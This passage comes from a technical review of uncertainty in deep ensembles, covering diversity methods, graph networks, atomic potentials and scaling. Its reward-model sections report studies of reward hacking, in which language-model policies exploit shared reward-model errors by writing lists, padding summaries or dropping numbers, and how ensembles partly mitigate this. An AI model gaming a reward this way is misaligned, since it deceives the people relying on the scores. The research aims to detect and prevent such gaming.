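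Another experiment measured uncertainty directly, which matters more here than the accuracy of the best member. Ensembles of four networks learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and D-BAT used the other five as its outside data. The ensembles then classified unfamiliar objects from CIFAR-100. An ordinary deep ensemble gave many of these objects a confidence above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's confidences were below 0.7. D-BAT reduced accuracy on the familiar classes only from 92% to 91.2%. The test favoured D-BAT, however, because its outside data were photographs of the same general kind as the test objects.

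*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which trains several output heads on a shared feature extractor. It encourages independence rather than disagreement by minimising the mutual information between two heads' predicted labels across a batch of unlabelled inputs. An ensemble's mutual information is a different quantity, which compares the members' probabilities on a single input. Suppose the batch contains equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, and one head assigns labels by colour with complete confidence.

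| What the other head follows | Share of inputs with different labels | Mutual information between the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0% | 0.69 nats |
| The opposite of colour | 100% | 0.69 nats |
| Shape | 50% | 0 |

Maximising disagreement favours the middle row, in which the second head still uses nothing but colour. Minimising mutual information favours shape.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training picture. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two had an accuracy of 34.8%, the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues 33.4%, and DivDis 82.4%. DivDis used 16 labelled pictures from the test distribution to pick the better head, but picking the better member of the ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from the diversity. The gradient penalty was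 at a disadvantage with two members because it worked best with dozens.

### What the unlabelled data must contain

These methods depend on outside data in which the features conflict. The proof for D-BAT requires inputs that carry one feature without the other. If every unlabelled picture showed a red circle or a blue square, colour and shape would always give the same answer, and no objective could distinguish a model that uses colour from one that uses shape. In the vehicle experiment, the outside data paired digits with photographs of frogs, cats and other subjects, but no cars or trucks, and accuracy was 58.0%, not far above guessing.

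This seriously limits a method meant to detect the unexpected. Someone who already has pictures of cows on sand, even unlabelled ones, knows roughly what kind of surprise to prepare for. Disagreement within the ensemble can then show that the background and the animal correspond to different labels. It is much less useful for detecting a conflict between two features that nobody thought to separate.

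Members can also disagree for a reason unrelated to the task. Suppose all the unlabelled pictures come from a different camera, which leaves a faint tint along the edge. A second model could follow colour when the tint is absent and reverse its answer when the tint is present. It would fit the training data and contradict the first model on every unlabelled picture without learning anything about shape. Both models would still answer A for a red square from the original camera. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features if telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature. Requiring independence rules out a simple reversal, but the second head could still use the tint to decide when to apply some other arbitrary rule.

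Forced disagreement can also cause false alarms. Real unlabelled data usually includes many ordinary inputs, and the agreement term penalises the models for giving the same correct answer on those too. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the usual pairwise measure counts all disagreements equally, whether or not they improve the ensemble.

Another difficulty is that training can't maximise the number of disagreements directly, because a count has no useful gradient, so researchers use smooth substitutes. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that several common substitutes are not Bayes consistent, which means that a model can minimise the substitute perfectly without maximising the actual disagreement. The paper analyses methods that measure or bound the effect of a distribution shift, but the replacement it proposes could also be used in methods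 like D-BAT.

### Tests from 2026

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) avoids the need for outside data by creating its own from satellite and aerial images. During training, it blurs each image with a probability of 0.3. Several output heads learn the correct labels on the sharp images, and a second term in the training objective rewards them for disagreeing on the blurred ones. The reward is a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. With equal weights, this is the same formula as an ensemble's mutual information, so training raises the same score that a user would later read.

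The blur replaces the outside collection, and the same restriction applies. A blurred red circle is still red and still roughly round, so its colour and shape do not conflict. The heads can satisfy the objective by responding to blur, and the objective does not require them to disagree about a sharp red square.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested diversity methods at scales from small problems to language models. On the joined digits and photographs, Yunis trained networks in successive rounds with a constraint on their gradients, and the later networks retained substantially more information about the photograph. With larger image models, this method no longer improved on independently trained networks. A penalty that discourages two networks from representing the same pairs of examples as similar did improve on them, by a substantial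 margin. The test was how well a linear classifier could use the networks' combined features on out-of-distribution images.

Yunis tried many variants of the similarity penalty on language models, along with a penalty on similar predictions and two schemes that give some words more weight than others. None produced a significantly lower loss on out-of-distribution text than an ensemble whose members differed only in their random seeds. One possible reason is that few features of language are as decisive as the digit in a joined image. Many weak clues help to predict the next word and none is sufficient alone, so ordinary training already leads a network to learn many of them, and a penalty makes less difference.

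## Members that share an architecture or a pretrained model

Besides simplicity bias, a shared architecture or pretrained model can make ensemble members extrapolate alike. Members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture, and those built on one pretrained model also start with the same features. The clearest measurements come from graph networks, from models of the forces between atoms, and from the reward models used to train language models.

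### Graph networks on a road map

A graph network makes predictions about linked items, such as points on a road network or papers that cite one another. In each layer, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing.

Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, used graph neural networks to fill in traffic speeds on a road network from the speeds at some of its nodes. Their ensemble had five members, each predicting a mean and a variance. They scored predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density a prediction assigns to the true value, averaged over test nodes. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

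| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The constant guess gives every node the mean and variance of the training speeds. The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately, but its uncertainty was so low that the constant guess assigned 2.8 times as much probability density to the true speeds, on a geometric average. The ensemble's uncertainty was low across the map and sometimes peaked at labelled nodes, where it should be lowest. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased away from the labelled nodes.

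This task suits the Gaussian process, because speeds vary smoothly along roads and the nodes carry no other useful information. But the ensembles also gained little on seven other datasets, including citation networks and molecules. In classification, a five-member ensemble gave the correct label at most about 1% more probability than a single network did, whereas earlier studies of image classifiers found gains of roughly 20%. In regression, the ensembles typically gained about 5%.

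Even this gain had little to do with the members' disagreement. Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's averaged predictions but removed the disagreement from its variance, leaving only the average of the members' predicted noise variances. The likelihood barely changed on two of the three regression datasets they examined this way. The ensemble was slightly better than one network because averaging made its predictions more accurate.

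Another test shifted the data by training on nodes whose neighbours have few links to one another and testing on nodes whose neighbours have many. On one dataset, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. The ensemble's likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%.

Vieira and colleagues tested whether the members had ended up with the same weights by averaging them into one network, which generally performed worse than a single member. They conclude that the members have different weights but compute nearly the same function. The difference in weights may be superficial, however. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its function unchanged, but averaging two copies with different orderings can produce a network that performs badly.

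### Why smooth predictions cannot differ much

Vieira and colleagues derived a bound on how much the members can disagree when their predictions fit the labelled nodes and change little between neighbours. They measure smoothness by the Dirichlet energy, which for predictions z is

E(z) = Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs of nodes

Let f be one member's predictions, f̄ the average over members, and e = f − f̄ that member's deviation. The cross terms cancel on averaging, just as they do in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, so

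average E(e) = average E(f) − E(f̄)

Let ρ be an upper limit on the members' average energy E(f). The labels differ between nodes, so any prediction that fits them, including the average f̄, has at least some minimum energy E_min. The average energy of the members' deviations from f̄ is therefore at most the spare energy, ρ − E_min.

If every member fits the labels exactly, the deviations are zero at the labelled nodes. A deviation that is zero there and changes little from node to node cannot become large nearby. The variance across members, summed over all nodes, then satisfies

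total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here λ is the lowest energy of any signal that is zero at the labelled nodes and whose squared values sum to 1. λ is small when some nodes are many links away from any labelled node, or connect to one only through a bottleneck.

Suppose a path of 11 nodes has the label 0 at one end and 1 at the other. The smoothest fit is a straight line with ten steps of 0.1, so E_min = 0.1, and λ is 0.098.

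| Members' average energy ρ | Spare energy | Limit on total variance | Corresponding spread per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.2 | 1.0 |

The last column is the square root of the average variance over the nine unlabelled nodes. If the labels are 100 links apart instead of ten, λ falls to about 0.001, and a spare energy of 0.01 allows a spread of 0.32 per node.

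Real networks do not fit their labels perfectly. If the average squared error is at most ε² at each of the |S| labelled nodes, the bound becomes

total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min + α|S|ε²) / λ_α

for any positive α, with E_min now the lowest energy that fits the labels to within ε. In λ_α, a signal no longer has to be zero at the labelled nodes but pays a penalty of α times its squared values there. A larger α ties the deviations more firmly to zero but also magnifies the training-error term, so the tightest bound comes from the α that balances the two. The labels are essential to the argument. Without them, each member could add its own constant to all its predictions, which changes no difference between neighbours but makes the variance as large as one likes.

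Message passing tends to keep ρ low because it mixes neighbours' features. In a simplified graph network without biases, the energy of the features shrinks geometrically with the number of layers if the weights are not too large. Vieira and colleagues illustrated this on a path of 100 nodes. Ordinary networks, which ignore the links, disagreed freely between the labelled nodes, while graph networks deviated smoothly and the deeper ones barely disagreed.

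The bound is only an upper limit, and it does not fully explain the road-network result. Since λ falls when nodes are poorly connected to labels, the theorem allows disagreement to increase with distance from the labelled nodes, but in the ensemble it did not. The Bayesian network, which also relies on message passing, was less overconfident, so the training procedure probably matters as well. But that network had half as many hidden units per layer and a prior whose scale was 177.7 times that of a standard initialisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

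### Two atoms and ten training points

Neural networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them can replace much slower quantum-mechanical calculations. Simulations often move the atoms into arrangements that the training data do not cover, and many researchers use an ensemble to detect this.

Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, began with a case simple enough to plot. The energy of two atoms at distance r follows the Lennard-Jones formula

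E(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

where ε is the depth of the energy well and σ = 0.34 nanometres. They trained eight networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 units, on ten distances between about 0.35 and 0.45 nanometres. Outside that range, the members left the true curve in much the same way.

At large distances, networks with tanh or sigmoid units predicted energies that were too low, while networks with ReLU or similar units predicted energies that were too high. Kahle and Zipoli suspect that the ReLU-like networks extend the slope at the last training points. That would explain why their predictions were too high, since the tangent to the true energy curve at 0.45 nanometres reaches +0.95ε at 0.7 nanometres, where the true energy is −0.05ε. If every member of an ensemble uses the same kind of unit, comparing their predictions won't reveal that another kind would have erred in the opposite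 direction.

They then gave each hidden unit an activation function chosen at random from five. The members' predictions spread out more at large distances, and the spread became a better guide to the error. At short distances, the members still shared an error because their curves were all too shallow. The true energy rises from −0.5ε at 0.35 nanometres to 9.5ε at 0.30, whereas the tangent at 0.35 reaches only 1.4ε at 0.30. None of the five functions grows faster than a straight line, so mixing them does little to help the members reproduce such a steep rise.

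A Bayesian network did better at both short and long distances. Kahle and Zipoli drew 100 sets of weights from an approximate posterior distribution, using a prior with a standard deviation of about 32 for each weight. The uncertainty rose sharply at those distances and modestly in a gap between training points. A small network can therefore extend the same data in many different ways, but ordinary training from random starting weights seems to reach only a narrow range of them.

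### Aluminium, water, benzene and carbon

Kahle and Zipoli next tested eight-member ensembles on realistic systems. They trained one on an aluminium surface at up to 1,000 kelvin and included simulations at 1,500 kelvin in the tests. For water and benzene, they trained on the lowest-energy arrangements and tested on the rest. The table gives the factor by which the ensemble's spread would have to grow to cover the errors in the predicted forces.

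| System | Type of network | To cover 90% of errors | To cover all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | DeePMD | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | DeePMD | 7.7 | No such number |
| Benzene molecule | NequIP | 1.4 | 8.2 |

If the errors were Gaussian and the spread were their true standard deviation, multiplying the spread by 1.6 would cover 90% of them. The factor for the benzene ensemble was close to that. In water, some predictions had zero spread but were still wrong, so no factor could cover their errors. The benzene test used a different type of network and a different substance, and it is unclear which made the spread more reliable.

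Multiplying the spread by a constant corrects its size but doesn't change how the predictions rank by spread. That ranking was also poor for aluminium at 1,500 kelvin, where the predictions with the largest spread had only slightly larger errors than the rest. Choosing new training examples at random would therefore have worked about as well as choosing them by disagreement.

The carbon experiments of Kurniawan and colleagues show that the source of randomness can matter little when the architecture is fixed. On ordinary test data, the results varied more between carbon structures than between their four kinds of ensemble. Under strong compression, the spread of all four levelled off or fell while the error grew. This happened in diamond when they changed the spacing of the atoms by up to 10%, and in graphene and graphite when they extended the range to 20%.

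Diamond was the worst case. When the crystal was stretched, its true energy rose but the predicted energy flattened, and most of the reference values lay outside the ensembles' one-standard-deviation bands. The training set contained 759 diamond configurations, but Kurniawan and colleagues plotted the networks' inputs, which describe the atoms' surroundings, and found that those from the stretched and compressed crystals barely overlapped with the training data.

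Kurniawan and colleagues also checked whether tanh saturation explains the falling spread. In graphene compressed by about a fifth, the last hidden layer's outputs clustered at the extremes of the tanh function, and the spread was low. At a milder compression, the outputs were more varied and the spread was higher. But the outputs also clustered at the extremes near the normal spacing, within the training range, so they concluded that saturation is not the full explanation. This is weak evidence against the saturation explanation, because the training data keep the spread low near the normal spacing anyway.

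Stronger evidence comes from SchNet, a graph network normally built with units that do not saturate for large positive inputs. Its ensembles were also overconfident, and in some cases their spread levelled off. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that the members may lack the information to produce meaningfully different predictions so far from the data, though this describes the result more than it explains it.

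Increasing dropout did not solve the problem. Switching off more than the original 10% of units widened the uncertainty for stretched diamond but had little effect under compression. At 80%, the networks could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

### Reward models and their pretraining

Sharing a pretrained model gives the members more in common than sharing an architecture does. The effect has been studied most closely in reward models, which score a language model's answers. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, and its developers fine-tune it on pairs of answers that people have compared. If r is its score, it predicts that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ with probability

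sigmoid(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

A second language model, the policy, then learns to produce answers with high scores. This training moves its answers away from those that people compared, and especially toward answers that the reward model overrates. Developers call this reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models would protect against it if its members disagreed about the overrated answers.

In an early test, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the initial weights of the last layer and resampling the data. The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, but its epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with its errors. Having people compare the answers on which the members disagreed most worked no better than having them compare answers chosen at random. Gleave and Irving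 suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause. They conjectured a trade-off in which staying close to the pretrained state lets a model be fine-tuned with little data but also keeps the members alike.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this suspicion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The models in each set of 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of online posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

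The models differed more when they had to choose the best of many candidate summaries. With 16 candidates, two random picks would match 6% of the time, but two of the largest models picked the same summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

Models from the same pretraining run were also more likely to share scoring errors. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 higher on average than a single sample. Scores from other models in the same pretraining run rose 89% as much, and scores from models in other runs rose 76% as much. At least part of that difference must be error, because the pretraining seed doesn't affect how good a summary is.

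Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than an answer taken from the policy without this selection.

| Reward model | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

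These figures use the plain average of the members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation, which penalises answers that the members disagree about, reduced the 90.0% to 89.5%, though it helped slightly for the smallest models. As with the graph networks, the ensemble was useful mainly because averaging improved the predictions.

The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members, so it could share their errors. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking when the policy was trained by reinforcement learning.

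### Faults that every reward model shared

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy much further from its starting point than choosing among samples does. With the smallest reward models, loosening the constraint keeping the policy near its starting point made its summaries worse, as judged by the larger reward model. Using an ensemble of models from different pretraining runs reduced this decline but did not prevent it. The average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with an ensemble of five models fine-tuned with different seeds, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with an ensemble of five models pretrained with different seeds.

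Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies developed the same behaviors whether the reward came from any single member or from an ensemble of models pretrained with different seeds. Assistants began to answer in lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data but about half of the answers after training with the ensemble. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

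Length is a simple feature, and a short, vague summary contains little that could be false. Eisenstein and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy, which ensembles improved only slightly. More generally, they argue that training moves answers away from close comparisons, where the reward models can disagree, and into a region where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### What the scores cannot reveal

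Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much protection an ensemble offers when its members' errors are correlated. Suppose J reward models each score an answer as its true quality plus an error. The errors have mean zero, variance σ² and average correlation ρ (no longer the energy limit of the graph bound). Then

variance of the averaged error = σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

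expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The variance due to disagreement between members and the variance due to their shared error always add up to σ², the error variance of a single member. As the correlation ρ between members' errors rises, disagreement falls and shared error grows by the same amount, but comparing the members doesn't reveal the shared error. The averaged score of J members is as reliable as the average of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models, which is the effective size of the ensemble.

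This matters more when someone searches for the highest-scoring answer. If the errors are Gaussian and v is the variance of the averaged error, the highest score among K candidates exceeds that candidate's true value by at most √(2v ln K) on average. The table applies these formulas to five models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation of errors | Variance of averaged error | Expected disagreement | Effective size | Limit on overrating, best of 64 |
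|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 2.77 |

For a single model, the limit is 2.88.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that nobody can recover the shared error from the scores alone. If an answer's true quality rises by any amount h and every model's error falls by h, the scores stay the same. A useless answer that every model overrates can therefore get the same scores as a good answer that they all rate correctly. Telling them apart requires an outside measurement, such as a human judgement or an exact check of the answer.

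A panel of four reward models from three model families had an estimated effective size of about 1.5. This estimate may be too low, because the errors were measured against another learned model, and any error in that model appears as an error shared by the whole panel.

In a further test with five models on school mathematics problems, penalising disagreement did not select correct answers significantly more often than plain averaging. Only 3% of the policy's attempts were correct, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

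### Whether mixing restores disagreement

Mixing architectures or pretraining runs restores disagreement about predictions that a shared architecture or run had determined. Random activation functions worked for the atomic pair at long distances because each type of unit extrapolated differently. New pretraining seeds worked when the choice between two summaries depended on chance differences between pretraining runs. Neither helped when all members erred for the same reason, such as having no unit that grows fast enough or training on data in which longer summaries did slightly better.

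Using different model families does not guarantee independence either. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 analysis by Guneet Kohli in which nine language-model judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. By the formula for effective size, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab's own experiments do not settle how much a second family helps, because both two-model panels they compared came from a single family.

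Increasing disagreement can also reduce accuracy. Adding networks that ignore the graph's links would increase the spread of an ensemble of graph networks, but some of that spread would come from members that discard useful information. Vieira and colleagues leave open whether other graph architectures would do better. Graph transformers, for example, might disagree more or less than message-passing networks, depending on how smooth their learned predictions are.

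For language models, Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each achieved a win rate of 85.0% on summaries, about the same as the 85.3% of a single model with 3 billion parameters. This was the same ensemble of five that rewarded the lists and the overlong summaries.

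## Why larger members disagree less

Graph networks can agree too much even at ordinary sizes. With many other kinds of network, ensemble members disagree less as they get larger. One proposed explanation is that a large network already behaves like an ensemble, so comparing several large networks amounts to comparing averages.

### Ensembles of ensembles

Suppose we divide many trained networks into groups of M, average the predictions within each group, and treat each group as one member of a larger ensemble. If the networks are independent and their predictions for some input have variance σ², the group averages have variance σ²/M. Kirsch (2024) points out in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement between the groups must therefore shrink toward zero as M grows, whatever the input.

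An unfamiliar input might split the networks evenly, with each equally likely to give class A a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. With many groups, this gives the following figures.

| Networks per group | Standard deviation between groups | Mutual information between groups (nats) | Mutual information within groups (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.087 | 0.281 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.348 |
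| 64 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.363 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.368, the mutual information of all the networks. Averaging moves the disagreement inside the groups, where comparing the groups does not reveal it.

The averaged prediction stays at 0.5 throughout, so the predictive entropy still flags this input, but the mutual information between large groups does not.

Kirsch demonstrated the effect on a noisy sine curve with four training points, using ten groups of between 1 and 64 small tanh networks. As the groups got larger, they disagreed less across the whole input range. Random forests, which are averages of decision trees, behaved the same way. The arithmetic guarantees only that the groups converge to the average prediction of such models, and that average can still be wrong.

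In another experiment, Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and combined them into progressively larger ensemble members, from 24 members of one network each to two members of twelve. Mutual information on images of house numbers fell sharply, while the AUROC for detecting them fell slowly. Part of the drop in AUROC may be because two members give a much noisier estimate of disagreement than 24 do.

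### One wide network as an average

Kirsch conjectures that something similar happens inside a single wide network. Each unit sums the outputs of many units in the previous layer, and many image networks average their features over all positions in the image. If these operations average over partly independent components, an ensemble of wide networks is in effect an ensemble of ensembles.

To look for this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and Kirsch made the larger ones by multiplying both numbers by the same factor. He used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, as the unfamiliar data.

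| Width factor | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 82.4% |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 84.0% |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 84.7% |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 84.8% |

Disagreement fell on both datasets, but it fell more on the digits, so clothing became slightly easier to detect. A threshold chosen for the narrow networks would miss more clothing when applied to the wide ones, but choosing a new threshold would fix this. The problem is worse when disagreement falls mainly on inputs far from the training data, because unfamiliar inputs then score no higher than familiar ones, and no rescaling can separate them.

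The results in the table also don't fit a fully literal reading of the conjecture. If a network 128 times as wide averaged 128 independent components, its disagreement on clothing should have fallen to about 0.002. Instead, it fell by half and then levelled off, as if each wide network averaged only about two independent narrow ones.

To look for the hidden components more directly, Kirsch took one of the networks with a width factor of 64 and learned ten masks, each keeping some of its units and removing the rest. The training objective rewarded masks that differed from one another and still fitted the digits. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. The objective weakens this evidence, because rewarding different masks may create disagreement that the intact network never contained.

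Pretrained image classifiers needed no mask training. Kirsch removed the final averaging step, so each position in the image gave its own class scores, and treated the positions as ensemble members. For two of three residual networks tested on new photographs of the ImageNet classes, disagreement between 49 positions was somewhat better than the original model's entropy at identifying predictions to reject. For the third, the result depended on the measure. For a vision transformer, plain mutual information did worse than entropy. These photographs were not out-of-distribution inputs, and positions can disagree simply because the object fills only part of the picture. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising and says they do not establish the mechanism.

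### The uncertainty hole

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied the size of both the training set and the networks. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data and to rise with more parameters, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. Their networks had two hidden layers, and they measured uncertainty both with ensembles of ten networks and with dropout left on at test time.

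On MNIST, more data reduced the uncertainty as expected, but so did more parameters. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was instead highest along a diagonal from small networks with little data to large networks with a lot of data. Large networks trained on few examples should have been the most uncertain, but their uncertainty collapsed. This collapse is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy did not drop for the larger networks, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it.

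The same thing happened with an ensemble of ten ResNet-18s, which are standard convolutional networks. With fewer than about a thousand CIFAR-10 training images, adding more made the ensemble more uncertain about test images. Its uncertainty also hardly differed between correct answers and mistakes.

The effect on detection depended on the dataset. With MNIST, the ensembles were more uncertain about clothing than about digits at every network size, though the gap narrowed as the networks grew. With CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few images were less uncertain about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 test images, so the AUROC fell below chance. This reversal also occurred with small networks trained on many images, so size alone cannot be the cause. Large networks trained on many images detected the house numbers well.

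Averaging inside wide networks could explain why uncertainty falls with width, but not why it rises when a large network is given more data. Training length may contribute, because Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data, so smaller datasets meant fewer gradient steps. A follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the cause open. It proposes "conflictual" ensembles, whose loss pushes different members toward different classes, and reports that they restore both expected trends without reducing performance. The reason they restore the trend with network size is also unexplained.

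### Infinite width with fixed features

Theory offers a sharper test of the conjecture because it describes how networks behave as their width goes to infinity. Whether the conjecture holds in that limit depends on how the outputs and learning rates scale with width.

In the neural tangent kernel regime, the features stay fixed during training. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the known formula for such a network trained to convergence with squared loss. With a single training input x₁ and target y₁, it reduces to

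f(x) = f₀(x) + a(x) [y₁ − f₀(x₁)]

Here f₀ is the random function the network computes before training. The kernel sets the factor a(x), which measures how much correcting the prediction at x₁ also moves the prediction at x. At infinite width, every member has the same a(x) but a different f₀.

Suppose y₁ = 1 and a(x) = 0.5. One member starts at 0.7 on the training input and −0.4 on x, and another starts at −0.2 and 0.6.

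| | Before training, at x₁ | Before training, at x | After training, at x₁ | After training, at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Second member | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |

Both members fit the training example perfectly and still disagree about x. If f₀ has variance 1 at both inputs and correlation c between them, the variance across members after training is 1 + a² − 2ac, a formula that does not include width. The variance is 0.75 when a = c = 0.5, and it returns to 1 where a and c both fall to zero.

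This contradicts part of Kirsch's argument, which cites tangent-kernel theory for the claim that infinitely wide networks all converge to one function. Such networks share a kernel, but each keeps a remnant of its own starting function, f₀. The claim does hold if one subtracts f₀ from each network's output, as Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) do in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*. That leaves only the randomness of the kernel, which vanishes at infinite width. The formula also gives a finite variance for infinitely many parameters, which undermines the expectation that uncertainty must keep rising as parameters are added.

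The conjecture has been proved for random-feature models, a simple class of models that keep their random hidden weights and train only the output weights. Here the output weights start from zero, so no starting function can leave a remnant. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved under mild conditions that if each model has more features than training examples, averaging infinitely many of them gives exactly the same prediction as a single infinitely wide model at every input. The spread between finite models therefore measures how far their predictions would move if they were made wider.

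If the features are Gaussian, the variance of a model with P features and n training examples is

v(x) · C / (P − n − 1)

where v(x) is the noise-free Gaussian process variance and C is the same for all inputs. With 100 training examples, going from 1,101 to 10,101 features cuts the variance to a tenth everywhere and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Multiplying by a constant would undo the fall. With ReLU features the ranking is less reliable: Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance then differed substantially from v(x) across the input range.

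### Infinite width with learned features

Real networks change their features during training, and one way of scaling them preserves this at any width. The simplest version divides the output layer's sum by the width, rather than by the square root of the width as in the tangent-kernel regime. Before training, the terms in the sum have random signs, so the sum grows only like the square root of the width. The starting function therefore shrinks to zero as the width grows, and so does the remnant of it that made the members differ.

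Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated that the variance remaining in this setting is, to leading order, proportional to 1/width. In networks with one hidden layer, stronger feature learning reduces it further. They also found that both greater width and stronger feature learning lowered the variance of the logits in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested how wide ordinary networks must be to approach the infinite-width limit. As width increased, the networks' logits on individual test inputs converged, as did their internal features. A width of about 128 was enough for CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, and about 512 for four passes through ImageNet. A transformer trained on Wikipedia text needed about 4,000. Narrower networks diverged from wider ones as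 training went on, and variance was much larger when the networks saw the same noisily labelled images many times.

Wide members can agree because they compute the same function. The infinite-width limit covers every input, including those far from the training data, where the shared function need not be right. However, the experiments measured agreement on test data of the same kind as the training data, and the theory assumes that the length of training stays fixed as width grows.

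These results support the predicted fall in disagreement but count against a literal reading of the conjecture. Vyas and colleagues found that when networks were trained on each example only once, a large ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. Averaging had removed the variance but left an error that the narrow networks shared, so a wide network must do something that an average of narrow ones does not.

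### Language models

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports the most extensive measurements on large models. The researchers compared publicly released models that differed only in their seed, pairs from successive releases of similar size, and small models they trained themselves. They measured disagreement as the average loss of the members minus the loss of the normalised geometric mean of their predictions. Mutual information gave similar trends.

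Disagreement fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent between 0.08 and 0.20. At that rate, models with a thousand times as many parameters would disagree 25% to 58% as much. If disagreement were proportional to 1/width, only 3% to 10% would remain, depending on whether depth grows too. Disagreement therefore fell far more slowly than independent averaging or infinite-width theory would suggest.

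The members' errors also fell with size, and faster than their disagreement did. In the Pythia family, the fitted laws imply that a hundredfold increase in parameters cuts the avoidable part of the loss to 41% of its original value and the disagreement to 53%. Larger members disagreed less mostly because they were less often wrong, and their disagreement grew as a share of the error. The size of that share depends on the loss that a perfect model would still have, which nobody knows exactly.

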